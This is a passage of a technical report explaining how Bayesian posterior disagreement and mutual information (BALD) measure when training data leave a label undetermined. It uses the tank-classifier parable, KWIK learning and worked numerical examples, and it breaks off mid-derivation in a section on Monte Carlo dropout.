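# Bayesian posterior disagreement and mutual information as measures of epistemic ambiguity

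## Why training data can leave a concept undetermined

In supervised machine learning, a program receives example inputs with their correct labels and must label new inputs. Many rules can fit the same examples. When those rules give a new input different labels, the examples don't determine its label, and a program that reports only one rule's answer doesn't reveal this. A Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over all the rules and measures how much the probable ones disagree about the new input, usually with mutual information, a quantity from information theory. Researchers use this measure to choose which inputs a person should label next and to flag predictions that deserve less trust.

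The standard illustration is a parable told by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that it was sorting the pictures by brightness, because every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American tank from a cloudy one.

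The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict one another on the decade, the number of photographs and the feature the network learned. The 1992 article that Taylor and colleagues cite describes a network trained to distinguish tanks from empty woods, not Soviet tanks from American ones, and calls the story a legend. The story most likely began with a remark that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered making at a talk in the 1960s. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, since the pictures with tanks looked sunny and the others cloudy. Nobody seems to have shown that it had. Taylor and colleagues also report a case from a named source, Tom Dietterich, who told them that a classifier in his laboratory had learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size of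 the bubbles, because his colleagues had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days.

The network in the parable classifies all its training pictures correctly. Tank type and weather can combine to give four kinds of picture, but the army supplied only two. The rules "Soviet tanks are the ones with this shape" and "Soviet tanks are the ones in bright pictures" fit those two kinds equally well, but they classify an American tank in sunshine differently.

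Taylor and colleagues call the task of noticing this *inductive ambiguity identification*. The program must detect automatically that the training data do not settle a case, and ask a person only when necessary. Without that last condition, a program that asked about everything would meet the definition and be useless. Asking about borderline cases is not enough either. A program that classifies tanks by brightness could use all its questions to find the exact light level at which "American" turns into "Soviet", and never ask anyone about the sunny American tank.

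### Hypotheses and their probabilities

A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an answer for every possible input. "Bright photographs show Soviet tanks" is one. The answer can also be a probability, as in "a bright photograph shows a Soviet tank with probability 0.9".

A neural network's *weights* determine its hypothesis. The network multiplies its inputs by these numbers and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, brightness (+1 for sunny, −1 for cloudy) and shape (+1 for Soviet, −1 for American). It computes w₁ × brightness + w₂ × shape and classifies the tank as Soviet if the sum is positive. Weights of (1, 0) give the brightness hypothesis and (0, 1) the shape hypothesis. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 produces the same sums on the training photographs, +1 for each Soviet tank and −1 for each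 American one. For the sunny American tank, the sum is w₁ − w₂, which can be any number. Ordinary training stops at one such pair, and nothing in its output shows that the other pairs fit the training photographs equally well.

A Bayesian learner keeps all of them in play. It starts from a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Suppose the prior gives 0.4 to shape, 0.4 to brightness, and 0.2 to a third hypothesis, that the labels have nothing to do with the pictures and a coin toss decided each one. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed labels if that hypothesis is true. For ten training photographs it is 1 for shape, 1 for brightness and (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, for the coin toss. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior*:

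p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h)

where h is a hypothesis and D the training data. The coin toss drops to about 0.0002, and shape and brightness get just under 0.5 each.

The data therefore rule out other hypotheses but do not distinguish brightness from shape. When two hypotheses have equal likelihoods, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. Another thousand photographs of the same two kinds would not change this ratio. If the prior favours simple rules and makes brightness nine times as probable as shape, the posterior ratio stays at nine to one.

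The learner predicts a label by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the sunny American tank, the predicted probability of "Soviet" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Without the coin toss, this is the smallest possible case of the problem, in which two equally likely hypotheses agree on all training inputs and give opposite predictions at one new input. This report calls it the *two-hypothesis example*.

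How uncertain is a prediction of 0.5? *Shannon entropy* puts a figure on the spread of a probability distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

with the sum running over the possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain answer has entropy 0, a 90/10 split has 0.325 nats, and a 50/50 split has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two answers allow.

### Two coins

The entropy of the averaged prediction does not distinguish uncertainty about a random outcome from uncertainty about its probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows this with two coins. The learner knows that the first coin is fair. The second has an unknown bias, and the learner's posterior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Averaging over the posterior gives a probability of 1/2 for heads with either coin, so the entropy is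 0.693 nats for both.

Yet if each coin lands heads ten times in a row, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss stays at 1/2 for the fair coin and rises to 11/12 for the coin of unknown bias. The uncertainty about the fair coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. The uncertainty about the other coin is partly aleatoric too, but it also has an *epistemic* part, which comes from lack of knowledge, here about the bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that additional information could reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that it could not, but they add that the division changes with the learner's setting, for instance when the learner gains a new input feature. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) draws the same distinction but says that in the philosophical sense all uncertainty is epistemic.

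In the two-hypothesis example, each hypothesis gives a definite answer, so all of the 0.693 nats come from not knowing which hypothesis is right.

### Ambiguity and novelty

An input is *ambiguous* when hypotheses that all fit the training data give different answers for it, as they do for the sunny American tank. Ambiguity differs from *novelty*, which is the distance of an input from the training inputs. The sunny American tank need not be very novel, because the training set has plenty of sunshine and plenty of American tanks, and only the combination is new. A Soviet tank in a desert glare far brighter than anything in the training set is novel, but it isn't ambiguous, at least between the shape and brightness hypotheses, which both give "Soviet".

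Work on classifiers that may decline to answer uses "ambiguity" in a different sense. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection". Its ambiguity covers inputs whose labels are random and inputs that no available hypothesis can get right, and more training data would not help with either. A more recent paper, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), uses the same pair of terms and ties novelty to regions with little or no training data. One observation from the 2021 survey still applies here. A filter that sits in front of the classifier and only compares inputs with the training set can typically do only novelty rejection. It cannot detect conflicting predictions because it does not examine predictions.

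### "Knows What It Knows" learning

There is a way to act on ambiguity without any probabilities over hypotheses. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a framework, KWIK for short, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but may not be wrong. Their simplest general algorithm works on a finite set of hypotheses with noise-free labels:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the labels seen so far.
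2. When a new input arrives, compute the answer of each remaining hypothesis.
3. If the answers agree, give that answer.
4. If they differ, output "I don't know", obtain the true label, and strike out every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" prompts a person to supply a label, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so a set of N hypotheses leads to at most N − 1 questions. The tank example has two hypotheses and so needs at most one question. The hypotheses disagree about the sunny American tank, a person labels it "American", and that label rules out the brightness hypothesis.

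Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs to ask at most 89 questions, while memorizing the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024.

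When answers are numbers, such as the probability that a picture shows a Soviet tank, requiring exact agreement is too strict, so the framework counts an answer as accurate if it lies within a tolerance ε of the truth. The learner asks when the surviving hypotheses differ by more than the tolerance allows. Each question takes more labels to settle when there is noise, because one random label can't rule a hypothesis out. Li and colleagues' bound for learning the bias of a single coin to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 tosses.

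The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the inputs, so it doesn't require future pictures to resemble the training pictures. Taylor and colleagues value KWIK for this reason, since most work on active learning (the study of learners that choose which labels to request) either depends on this resemblance or is limited to very simple hypotheses.

Some sets of hypotheses take an impractical number of questions to learn without error. One example is the set of rules of the form "positive only if these particular features are all present", with n features to choose from. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2 to the power n/2, which is about a million for forty features.

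More seriously, the guarantee of accurate answers assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the set from the start. If a learner's hypotheses all classify tanks by brightness and differ only in where they put the threshold, they will all label an American tank in full sunshine "Soviet". Because they agree, the learner will confidently give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues listed the case of a missing true hypothesis as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues cite a later variant that tolerates some violations of the assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even for linear rules. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk on the 2016 agenda, says the actual universe won't be in the learner's set, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner.

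Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but also produces more disagreement among those that fit the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with rectangles that classify points inside them as positive and points outside as negative. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, the rectangles that fit their training data agree on two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, they agree on none. A large neural network can represent far more hypotheses than that. Under KWIK's all-or-nothing treatment, a single far-fetched hypothesis that fits the data is enough to force a question, so a learner with a rich enough set would ask almost constantly.

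### A model with the right variables

A posterior assigns probabilities to hypotheses, whereas KWIK only keeps or discards them. Taylor and colleagues discuss Bayesian classifiers among the existing methods relevant to the problem, and list further study of them as one direction for research. Suppose the classifier has a variable L for how much light levels matter to the label, and keeps a probability distribution over L instead of one value. The confounded photographs leave L highly uncertain. Every value of L gives the same label for a Soviet tank in sunshine or an American tank under cloud, the two kinds of picture the army supplied, so those predictions stay confident. The label for an American tank in sunshine or a Soviet tank under cloud depends on L, so those predictions become uncertain. No one has to tell the system in advance that weather might be a problem. In the tiny network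 above, w₁ corresponds to L.

They require the model to have the right variables. If it cannot represent shape separately from brightness, it has no rival hypotheses that make different predictions, and the width of the posterior over L does not show whether the concept is ambiguous between the two. They call meeting this condition and tracking the distribution efficiently "quite difficult in practice", and say that more work is needed to find out when Bayesian classifiers will detect the ambiguities that matter. The Bayesian version therefore still relies on a weaker form of the realizability assumption.

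The MIRI talk is an attempt to quantify how much softening is possible. Let Q be the learner's prior over rules and P an unknown better prior, the one the learner ought to have had. The "grain of truth" assumption is that, for some fixed number k, Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. If P gives the shape rule a probability of 0.5 and k is 10, then Q must give it at least 0.05. The learner may badly underrate the true rule as long as it still gives that rule some probability. The talk reports only initial results under this assumption, for some settings such as learning from a stream of labelled examples.

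Even if the right rivals are present and have sensible probabilities, the learner still needs a way to decide which inputs to ask about. The entropy of the averaged prediction cannot separate the two coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the entropy of the posterior distribution over the predicted probability ignores where the mass lies. It is the same whether the mass is spread evenly over the middle half of the range from 0 to 1 or evenly over the two outer quarters, although the hypotheses roughly agree in the first case and clash in the second. Variance is higher in the second case. They object that variance peaks when half the mass sits at 0 and half at 1, not at the uniform distribution, which one might take for the state of least knowledge. That objection is weaker for a learner deciding whether to ask, because half at 0 and half at 1 is exactly the case of the sunny American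 tank.

A fair coin and the sunny American tank both yield an averaged prediction of 1/2 and an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the learner would learn something from a label only in the tank's case. A measure of disagreement between hypotheses should therefore be zero for the coin and large for the tank.

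## How mutual information measures disagreement

*Mutual information* is such a measure. It takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the uncertainty that the individual hypotheses already contain. Write θ for the parameters that determine a hypothesis (in a neural network, the weights), x for the new input, y for its unknown label and D for the training data. Then

I(y; θ | x, D) = H[p̄(y)] − E[H[p(y | x, θ)]]

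where p(y | x, θ) is the prediction of one hypothesis, p̄(y) is the average of all the predictions, and E stands for an average weighted by the posterior. H[p̄(y)] is the *predictive entropy*, which many papers call total uncertainty. The term after the minus sign is the *expected entropy*, often called aleatoric uncertainty. To get the predictive entropy, one averages the predictions and then takes the entropy. To get the expected entropy, one takes the entropy of each prediction and then averages.

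For the fair coin there is only one hypothesis, so the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. For the sunny American tank, each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to its answer, so the expected entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.693 nats. For the coin of unknown bias, the possible biases have an average entropy of exactly 0.5 nats, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats. After ten heads in a row it drops to 0.035, because the biases that remain probable all predict mostly heads.

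Mutual information can't be negative, because the entropy of an average of several distributions is at least as high as their average entropy. It is zero only when every hypothesis with any posterior probability makes the same prediction. It also can't exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal (2018) note in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, so it must be low when the averaged prediction is confident.

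### What a label would teach

The same number answers a different question: how much would the label of x be expected to reveal about the parameters? Before the label arrives, the learner's uncertainty about θ is the entropy of the posterior, H[θ | D]. Afterwards it is H[θ | D, x, y]. Since nobody knows the label yet, the learner averages over the labels it predicts, and the expected drop in entropy is

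H[θ | D] − E[H[θ | D, x, y]]

To see that this equals the formula above, take the ratio of the joint probability of y and θ to the probability they would have if they were independent:

r = p(y, θ | x, D) / (p̄(y) · p(θ | D))

Mutual information is the average of ln r. The joint probability of y and θ factors in two ways, so r equals both p(y | x, θ) / p̄(y) and p(θ | D, x, y) / p(θ | D). Averaging the logarithm of the first ratio gives the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, and averaging the logarithm of the second gives the same quantity as the expected drop in uncertainty about θ.

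The ratio of predictions also explains why "disagreement" is a fair word. Fix one hypothesis and average ln r over the labels that it predicts. The result is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of its prediction from the mean prediction, a standard measure of how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln (p(y) / q(y))

Averaging over hypotheses then gives I(y; θ | x, D) = E[KL(p(y | x, θ) ‖ p̄(y))]. Mutual information therefore measures how far the hypotheses' predictions are, on average, from their mean prediction p̄(y).

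Suppose two equally likely hypotheses assign the label "Soviet" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The predictive entropy is 0.693 and the expected entropy is 0.325, a difference of 0.368 nats. Whichever label arrives, the posterior over the hypotheses moves from 50/50 to 90/10 and its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325, again a drop of 0.368. The divergence of either prediction from the 50/50 mean is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, which is also 0.368.

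The two forms give the same value, but the parameter form requires much more computation. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that it requires a new posterior for every combination of candidate input and possible label. With 10,000 unlabelled pictures and two labels, that is 20,000 updates, each followed by an entropy calculation in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. These entropies are hard to estimate from samples without bias. The prediction form needs only the learner's current posterior and entropies over a handful of labels.

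### From experimental design to neural networks

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Shannon's entropy with a prior over parameters to measure how much we can expect to learn from an experiment. He had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, note that statisticians still call the quantity Lindley's measure. In machine learning, the input corresponds to the experiment and the label to its outcome.

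MacKay (1992) applied the idea to selecting training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, crediting Lindley and a 1985 paper by Luttrell. He derived three criteria, which measure information about different things. All three assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and he warned that this "may prove to be their main weakness". If all the hypotheses share a mistake, mutual information is zero, which is the realizability problem again. Paninski later started from the same objective, listed earlier uses in statistics, computer vision and machine learning, and called the literature "somewhat scattered".

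Houlsby and colleagues called the measure *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD, the name many machine-learning researchers now use. They read the prediction form as a search for inputs where the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings are confident. They contrasted it with an older method, query by committee, in which sampled hypotheses each vote for a label and the learner requests a label for the input with the most evenly split vote. The vote ignores how confident each hypothesis is. If half the committee gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.51 and the other half 0.49, the vote splits as evenly as it does for 0.9 and 0.1, but the mutual information is 0.0002 nats in the first case and 0.368 nats in the second.

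*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) helped popularize the reading of the two terms as kinds of uncertainty. It identified expected entropy with aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information with epistemic uncertainty, which other researchers dispute. Its networks receive an extra random input, so one setting of the weights can represent complicated noise. In one test, the correct output was close to either 10 sin x or 10 cos x, at random, and training examples became scarcer as x grew. A single hypothesis could predict both outputs, even where they were far apart, so expected entropy followed the gap between the two curves and was lowest near their crossing. Mutual information rose towards the inputs with few examples.

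### The variance version

When the answer is a number and not a class, variance can take the place of entropy. Depeweg and colleagues use the law of total variance:

Var(y | x, D) = Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]) + E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)]

The variance of the hypotheses' mean predictions measures their disagreement, and the average of their own variances measures the noise they predict. Suppose a network estimates a tank's weight from a photograph. Half the posterior probability belongs to hypotheses that predict 30 tonnes and half to hypotheses that predict 40, all with a noise standard deviation of 3 tonnes. The disagreement is 25 squared tonnes, the noise is 9 and the total is 34. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking the square root of the total, here 5.8 tonnes, when squared units are awkward.

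Variance keeps growing as the predictions move apart, but mutual information levels off. If the second group predicted 400 tonnes instead of 40, the disagreement part of the variance would be over a thousand times as large. The mutual information still could not exceed 0.693 nats, because a label can at most show which of two equally likely groups is right.

For classes, the two measures nearly coincide when the hypotheses differ only a little. Smith and Gal show that the variance of the predicted class probabilities is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. They offer this as a reason why variance, a rather ad hoc score, had worked well in earlier studies. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive a version for large training sets. With two classes it reads

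I ≈ Var(p) / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of one class and Var(p) is the variance of the model's prediction of it, a form that MacKay had already noted. The denominator makes the same spread count for more near certainty. A standard deviation of 0.02 amounts to 0.0008 nats around p = 0.5 and to 0.0042 around p = 0.05.

Jain and Bates also show that mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples, n, grows. For the coin of unknown bias, it is about 1/(2n) after many tosses, or 0.005 nats after a hundred. Their proof assumes that the model includes the true distribution and that the data eventually identify the right parameters, but ambiguous training data violate the second assumption.

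### The two-hypothesis example in numbers

Young (2026) formalizes the two-hypothesis example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin toss, J, decides which hypothesis is true. All training examples have input 0, where the label is 1 with probability 1/2 regardless of J. At input 1, the label is 1 with probability ε if J = 0 and 1 − ε if J = 1. The learner has to predict the label at input 1.

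Both hypotheses assign the same likelihood to any training set, so the posterior stays at 50/50. At input 1, the averaged prediction is 1/2, which has entropy ln 2. Each hypothesis's own prediction is split ε to 1 − ε, with entropy h(ε). The mutual information is therefore ln 2 − h(ε), regardless of the number of training examples. With ε = 0, as in the sunny American tank example, it is 0.693 nats. With ε = 0.1, the hypotheses still favor opposite labels but include some label noise, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

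The table keeps the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 and varies the posterior probability of the hypothesis that predicts 0.1. The top row shows a case without disagreement, for comparison. All entropies are in nats.

| Posterior | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
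| One in ten gives 0.1, the rest 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.471 | 0.325 | 0.146 |
| One in a thousand gives 0.1, the rest 0.9 | 0.8992 | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.0018 |

A "sample" here is a *posterior sample*, one set of parameters drawn at random from the posterior, so more probable hypotheses are drawn more often.

Labels at the query can reduce the mutual information when further training examples can't. From the 50/50 row, one label moves the posterior to 90/10, the row with one dissenter in ten, and lowers the mutual information from 0.368 to 0.146. A second label lowers it to 0.021 if it agrees with the first, but restores the 50/50 posterior and the 0.368 if it contradicts the first. By Young's bound, the expected mutual information after k labels is at most 0.6 to the power k, which is below 0.007 for ten labels.

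Young extends the result to training data in which a small fraction of the inputs come from the place where the hypotheses differ. If one photograph in 2,000 shows a sunny American tank and the army supplies 1,000 photographs, the bound guarantees an expected mutual information of at least 0.092 nats, a quarter of the original. The number of examples needed to decide between the hypotheses is inversely proportional to the fraction of informative inputs.

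### Why posterior weight matters

The table's last three rows have the same two conflicting predictions, but the mutual information varies by a factor of 200. When the minority hypothesis has a small posterior probability w, the mutual information is roughly w times the divergence of its prediction from the majority's. That divergence is 1.76 nats for predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, so the mutual information is about 0.0018 nats when w is 0.001. Even if the two hypotheses assigned probability 1 to opposite answers, it would be only 0.0079 nats at that w.

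This matters if the dissenting hypothesis is the concept the designers had in mind. Suppose they meant the shape of the tank, and the prior favours brightness by 999 to 1 because a rule about brightness is much simpler. The confounded photographs never change that ratio, so for an American tank in sunshine the learner computes at most 0.0079 nats of mutual information. A coin whose bias the learner has estimated from fifty tosses yields about 0.01 nats. A learner that ranks its uncertainties by mutual information would therefore rate the coin as more worth asking about than the tank.

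A rule closer to "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning would instead keep every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least, say, one ten-thousandth of the most probable one's, and flag an input whenever two of those hypotheses make predictions that differ by more than 0.2. This rule raises no flag when all samples give 0.5 and treats the other three rows alike. But someone must choose the cutoff for plausible hypotheses, and with a rich set of hypotheses the rule would still flag inputs too often, as KWIK learning does.

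Whether the low value is a defect depends on how much one trusts the prior. If the 0.001 is a sound judgement, the learner is right to mostly ignore the dissenting hypothesis, which shifts the averaged prediction only from 0.9 to 0.8992, and most questions about such inputs would confirm the majority. But the 0.001 comes entirely from the prior, since the data never tested it, and a preference for simple rules is weak evidence about what a person meant by a label. Mutual information also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. MacKay considered this independence from any loss function a distinctive feature of the approach, and it is convenient when the goal is to gather knowledge. But someone who must decide whether to fire on the tank has reason to ask even when the odds against the dissenting hypothesis are a thousand to one.

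Mutual information can also be highest for the wrong disagreement, because it depends on posterior weight. If brightness has a probability of 0.9 and shape 0.1, the brightness hypotheses may still disagree about the threshold, with half of their probability on thresholds that classify a photograph taken at dusk as "Soviet". For a Soviet tank at dusk, the averaged probability of "Soviet" is then 0.55. Each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to its own answer, so the mutual information is 0.688 nats, compared with 0.325 for the sunny American tank. The learner would ask about the dusk picture first, which is the waste of questions that Taylor and colleagues wanted to avoid.

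As a partial remedy, Houlsby and colleagues divide the parameters into those of interest and *nuisance* parameters, and average the predictions over the nuisance parameters before taking the expected entropy. If the parameter of interest is which feature matters and the threshold is a nuisance, the brightness hypotheses together give the dusk picture a probability of 0.5. The picture's mutual information drops to 0.064, while that of the sunny American tank stays at 0.325. This method requires knowing beforehand which distinctions matter and having a model with separate parameters for them, and the weights of an ordinary neural network aren't separated in this way.

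### Estimating the measure from samples

No one can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network. Researchers instead use an *approximate posterior*, a distribution they can draw from, and replace the averages in the formula with averages over a limited number of samples. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, and Smith and Gal use essentially the same estimator. For an input with C possible classes and N posterior samples:

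1. Run the network once with each of the N sets of parameters, which gives N lists of C probabilities.
2. Average the lists class by class and take the entropy of the average.
3. Take the entropy of each list separately and average the N results.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2.

Three samples that give "Soviet" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.6 and a predictive entropy of 0.673. Their own entropies are 0.325, 0.500 and 0.325, with a mean of 0.384, so the estimated mutual information is the difference, 0.289 nats. The same calculation can be used on samples that don't come from a Bayesian posterior. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) say that the score applies to ensembles (groups of separately trained models), among other models, and that people often use it when the updating isn't Bayesian.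 For numerical outputs, Depeweg and colleagues draw many outputs from each sampled network and estimate the entropies from the distances between neighbouring draws, which becomes difficult when the output has many dimensions.

The estimate can't exceed ln(min(C, N)), where C is the number of classes and N is the number of samples. The ln C limit holds because no distribution over C classes has a larger entropy. The ln N limit holds because the estimate equals the information that a label gives about which of N equally likely samples produced it, and that is at most ln N nats. With a thousand classes and five networks, the maximum is therefore ln 5, or 1.61 nats, rather than ln 1000, or 6.91. Five networks that confidently name five different classes reach this maximum, and their score doesn't reveal whether a hundred more networks would have named a hundred more classes. Scores from ensembles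 of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable on such tasks.

Below the ceiling, the estimate is too low on average. The error comes from the entropy in step 2, because a small set of samples usually contains less variety than the posterior it came from. The average in step 3 is unbiased for any number of independent samples. With a single sample, the estimate is always zero. In the two-hypothesis example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, two samples coincide half the time, so the expected estimate is 0.184 instead of 0.368. It rises to 0.30 with five samples and 0.335 with ten. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

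The estimate is much less accurate when disagreement is rare. If one sample in a thousand disagrees with the rest, ten samples will all agree 99 times out of 100, and the estimate will be exactly zero. Nearly all the remaining sets of ten contain a single disagreeing sample and give an estimate of 0.146, about eighty times the true value. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one that disagrees. The rule that flags any plausible disagreement doesn't help if it relies on the same samples, because it can't compare predictions from a hypothesis that wasn't drawn.

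## How neural networks produce posterior samples

For a handful of hypotheses, Bayes' rule is a short sum. For a network with weights θ it reads

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights by running the network on the training data and measuring how well it predicts the labels. The denominator, called the *evidence*, adds up the numerator over every possible setting. Even a coarse grid of ten values per weight gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ settings for a network of a thousand weights, and modern networks have millions or billions. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) identifies this integral as the main obstacle to computing the posterior or sampling from it. Any two settings are easy to compare, because the evidence cancels out of the ratio of their posterior probabilities, but that doesn't show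 where the probable settings are.

The tank network is small enough that its posterior can be computed exactly, so it can serve as a check on each method. Its weights are w₁ for brightness and w₂ for shape, and the training photographs give information only about w₁ + w₂. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the targets of +1 and −1 have noise with variance 1. After N photographs, the posterior variance of w₁ + w₂ is 2/(1 + 2N), which is 0.095 for ten photographs and 0.001 for a thousand. The variance of w₁ − w₂, the output for the sunny American tank, stays at 2 regardless of the number of photographs. A good approximation should reproduce both variances.

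### Fitting a bell curve

*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with the closest member q of some family of simple distributions, where "closest" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, but it equals a constant minus the *evidence lower bound*:

L(q) = E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Raising L therefore brings q closer to the posterior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalizes q for straying from the prior. In the *mean-field* version, q treats all weights as independent, usually with a normal distribution for each. Training goes as follows:

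1. Give every weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. Draw a random number z from a standard normal distribution for each weight and set the weight to μ + σz.
3. Run the network on a batch of data, estimate L, and adjust every μ and σ to increase it.
4. When training ends, repeat step 2 to draw as many posterior samples as needed.

This doubles the number of trained parameters. Treating the weights as independent can also produce unwarranted confidence, as the tank network shows. The closest mean-field distribution gives each weight a variance of 1/(1 + N), so the variance of w₁ − w₂ is 0.18 after ten photographs and 0.002 after a thousand, when it should be 2. The approximation becomes confident about the sunny American tank because of photographs that are irrelevant to it. Modelling how all the weights vary together would avoid this, but for a million weights it requires a table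 of a trillion numbers. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, offer a compromise that models only a few joint directions of variation.

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that the independence assumption does less harm in deep networks. Simple distributions over several layers of weights can combine into complicated distributions over predictions, and in principle three sufficiently wide layers are enough to express any of them. He considers sampling a more practical problem. Draws from a million independent bell curves of equal width nearly all land about a thousand standard deviations from the centre, on a thin shell that he calls a soap bubble. Gradients estimated from these scattered draws are noisy, which makes large networks harder to train.

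The *Laplace approximation* starts from an ordinary network trained with a penalty on large weights, which finds a peak of the posterior, θ_MAP. It approximates the posterior by a normal distribution with mean θ_MAP and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln p(D, θ) at θ_MAP. H measures how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak, so the normal distribution is wide in directions where the posterior is flat. For the tank network, the approximation is exact because the posterior is normal.

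For a large network, H is again a table with as many rows and columns as there are weights. Keeping only its diagonal brings back the mean-field error, with the same values of 0.18 and 0.002. A common alternative is to apply the approximation only to the last layer and fix the others. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) uses this method, and keeps only the diagonal even within the last layer for its largest image network and its language networks. All samples from a last-layer approximation share the features that the earlier layers compute, so if those layers discarded the shape of the tank, resampling the last layer cannot recover it.

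### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step the program switches off randomly chosen units, so that the network can't rely on any particular combination of them. The training loss is

(1/N) Σ E(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λ Σ (‖W‖² + ‖b‖²)

where ŷᵢ is the output for training example i under a fresh random choice of units (a *mask*), E is the prediction error, and the second sum, over the weights W and biases b of all layers, is the usual *weight decay* penalty. Normally the units all stay on after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to keep switching them off:

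1. Draw a random mask for the whole network and run the new input through it.
2. Repeat T times with fresh masks, treating each masked network as one posterior sample.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and use their spread as the measure of uncertainty.

For classification, mutual information is estimated directly from the T lists of probabilities. For regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the T outputs plus the variance of the noise. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Training doesn't change, so the method works on any network already trained with dropout.

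Their argument that these are posterior samples runs through the variational objective. Let q be the distribution that dropout produces, in which each weight matrix is a trained matrix M with random columns set to zero. Each column survives with a fixed probability p, and only M is trained. The data term of the objective, E_q[ln p(D | θ)], is a sum over training examples. Estimate each part of the sum with a single draw from q, which means a single mask, and the result is the error term of the dropout loss. For a normal prior, the term KL(q ‖ prior) comes out approximately as a constant times the squared size of the weights, which is weight decay. After division by N and by the precision τ (the inverse of the noise variance), the two losses match if

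λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

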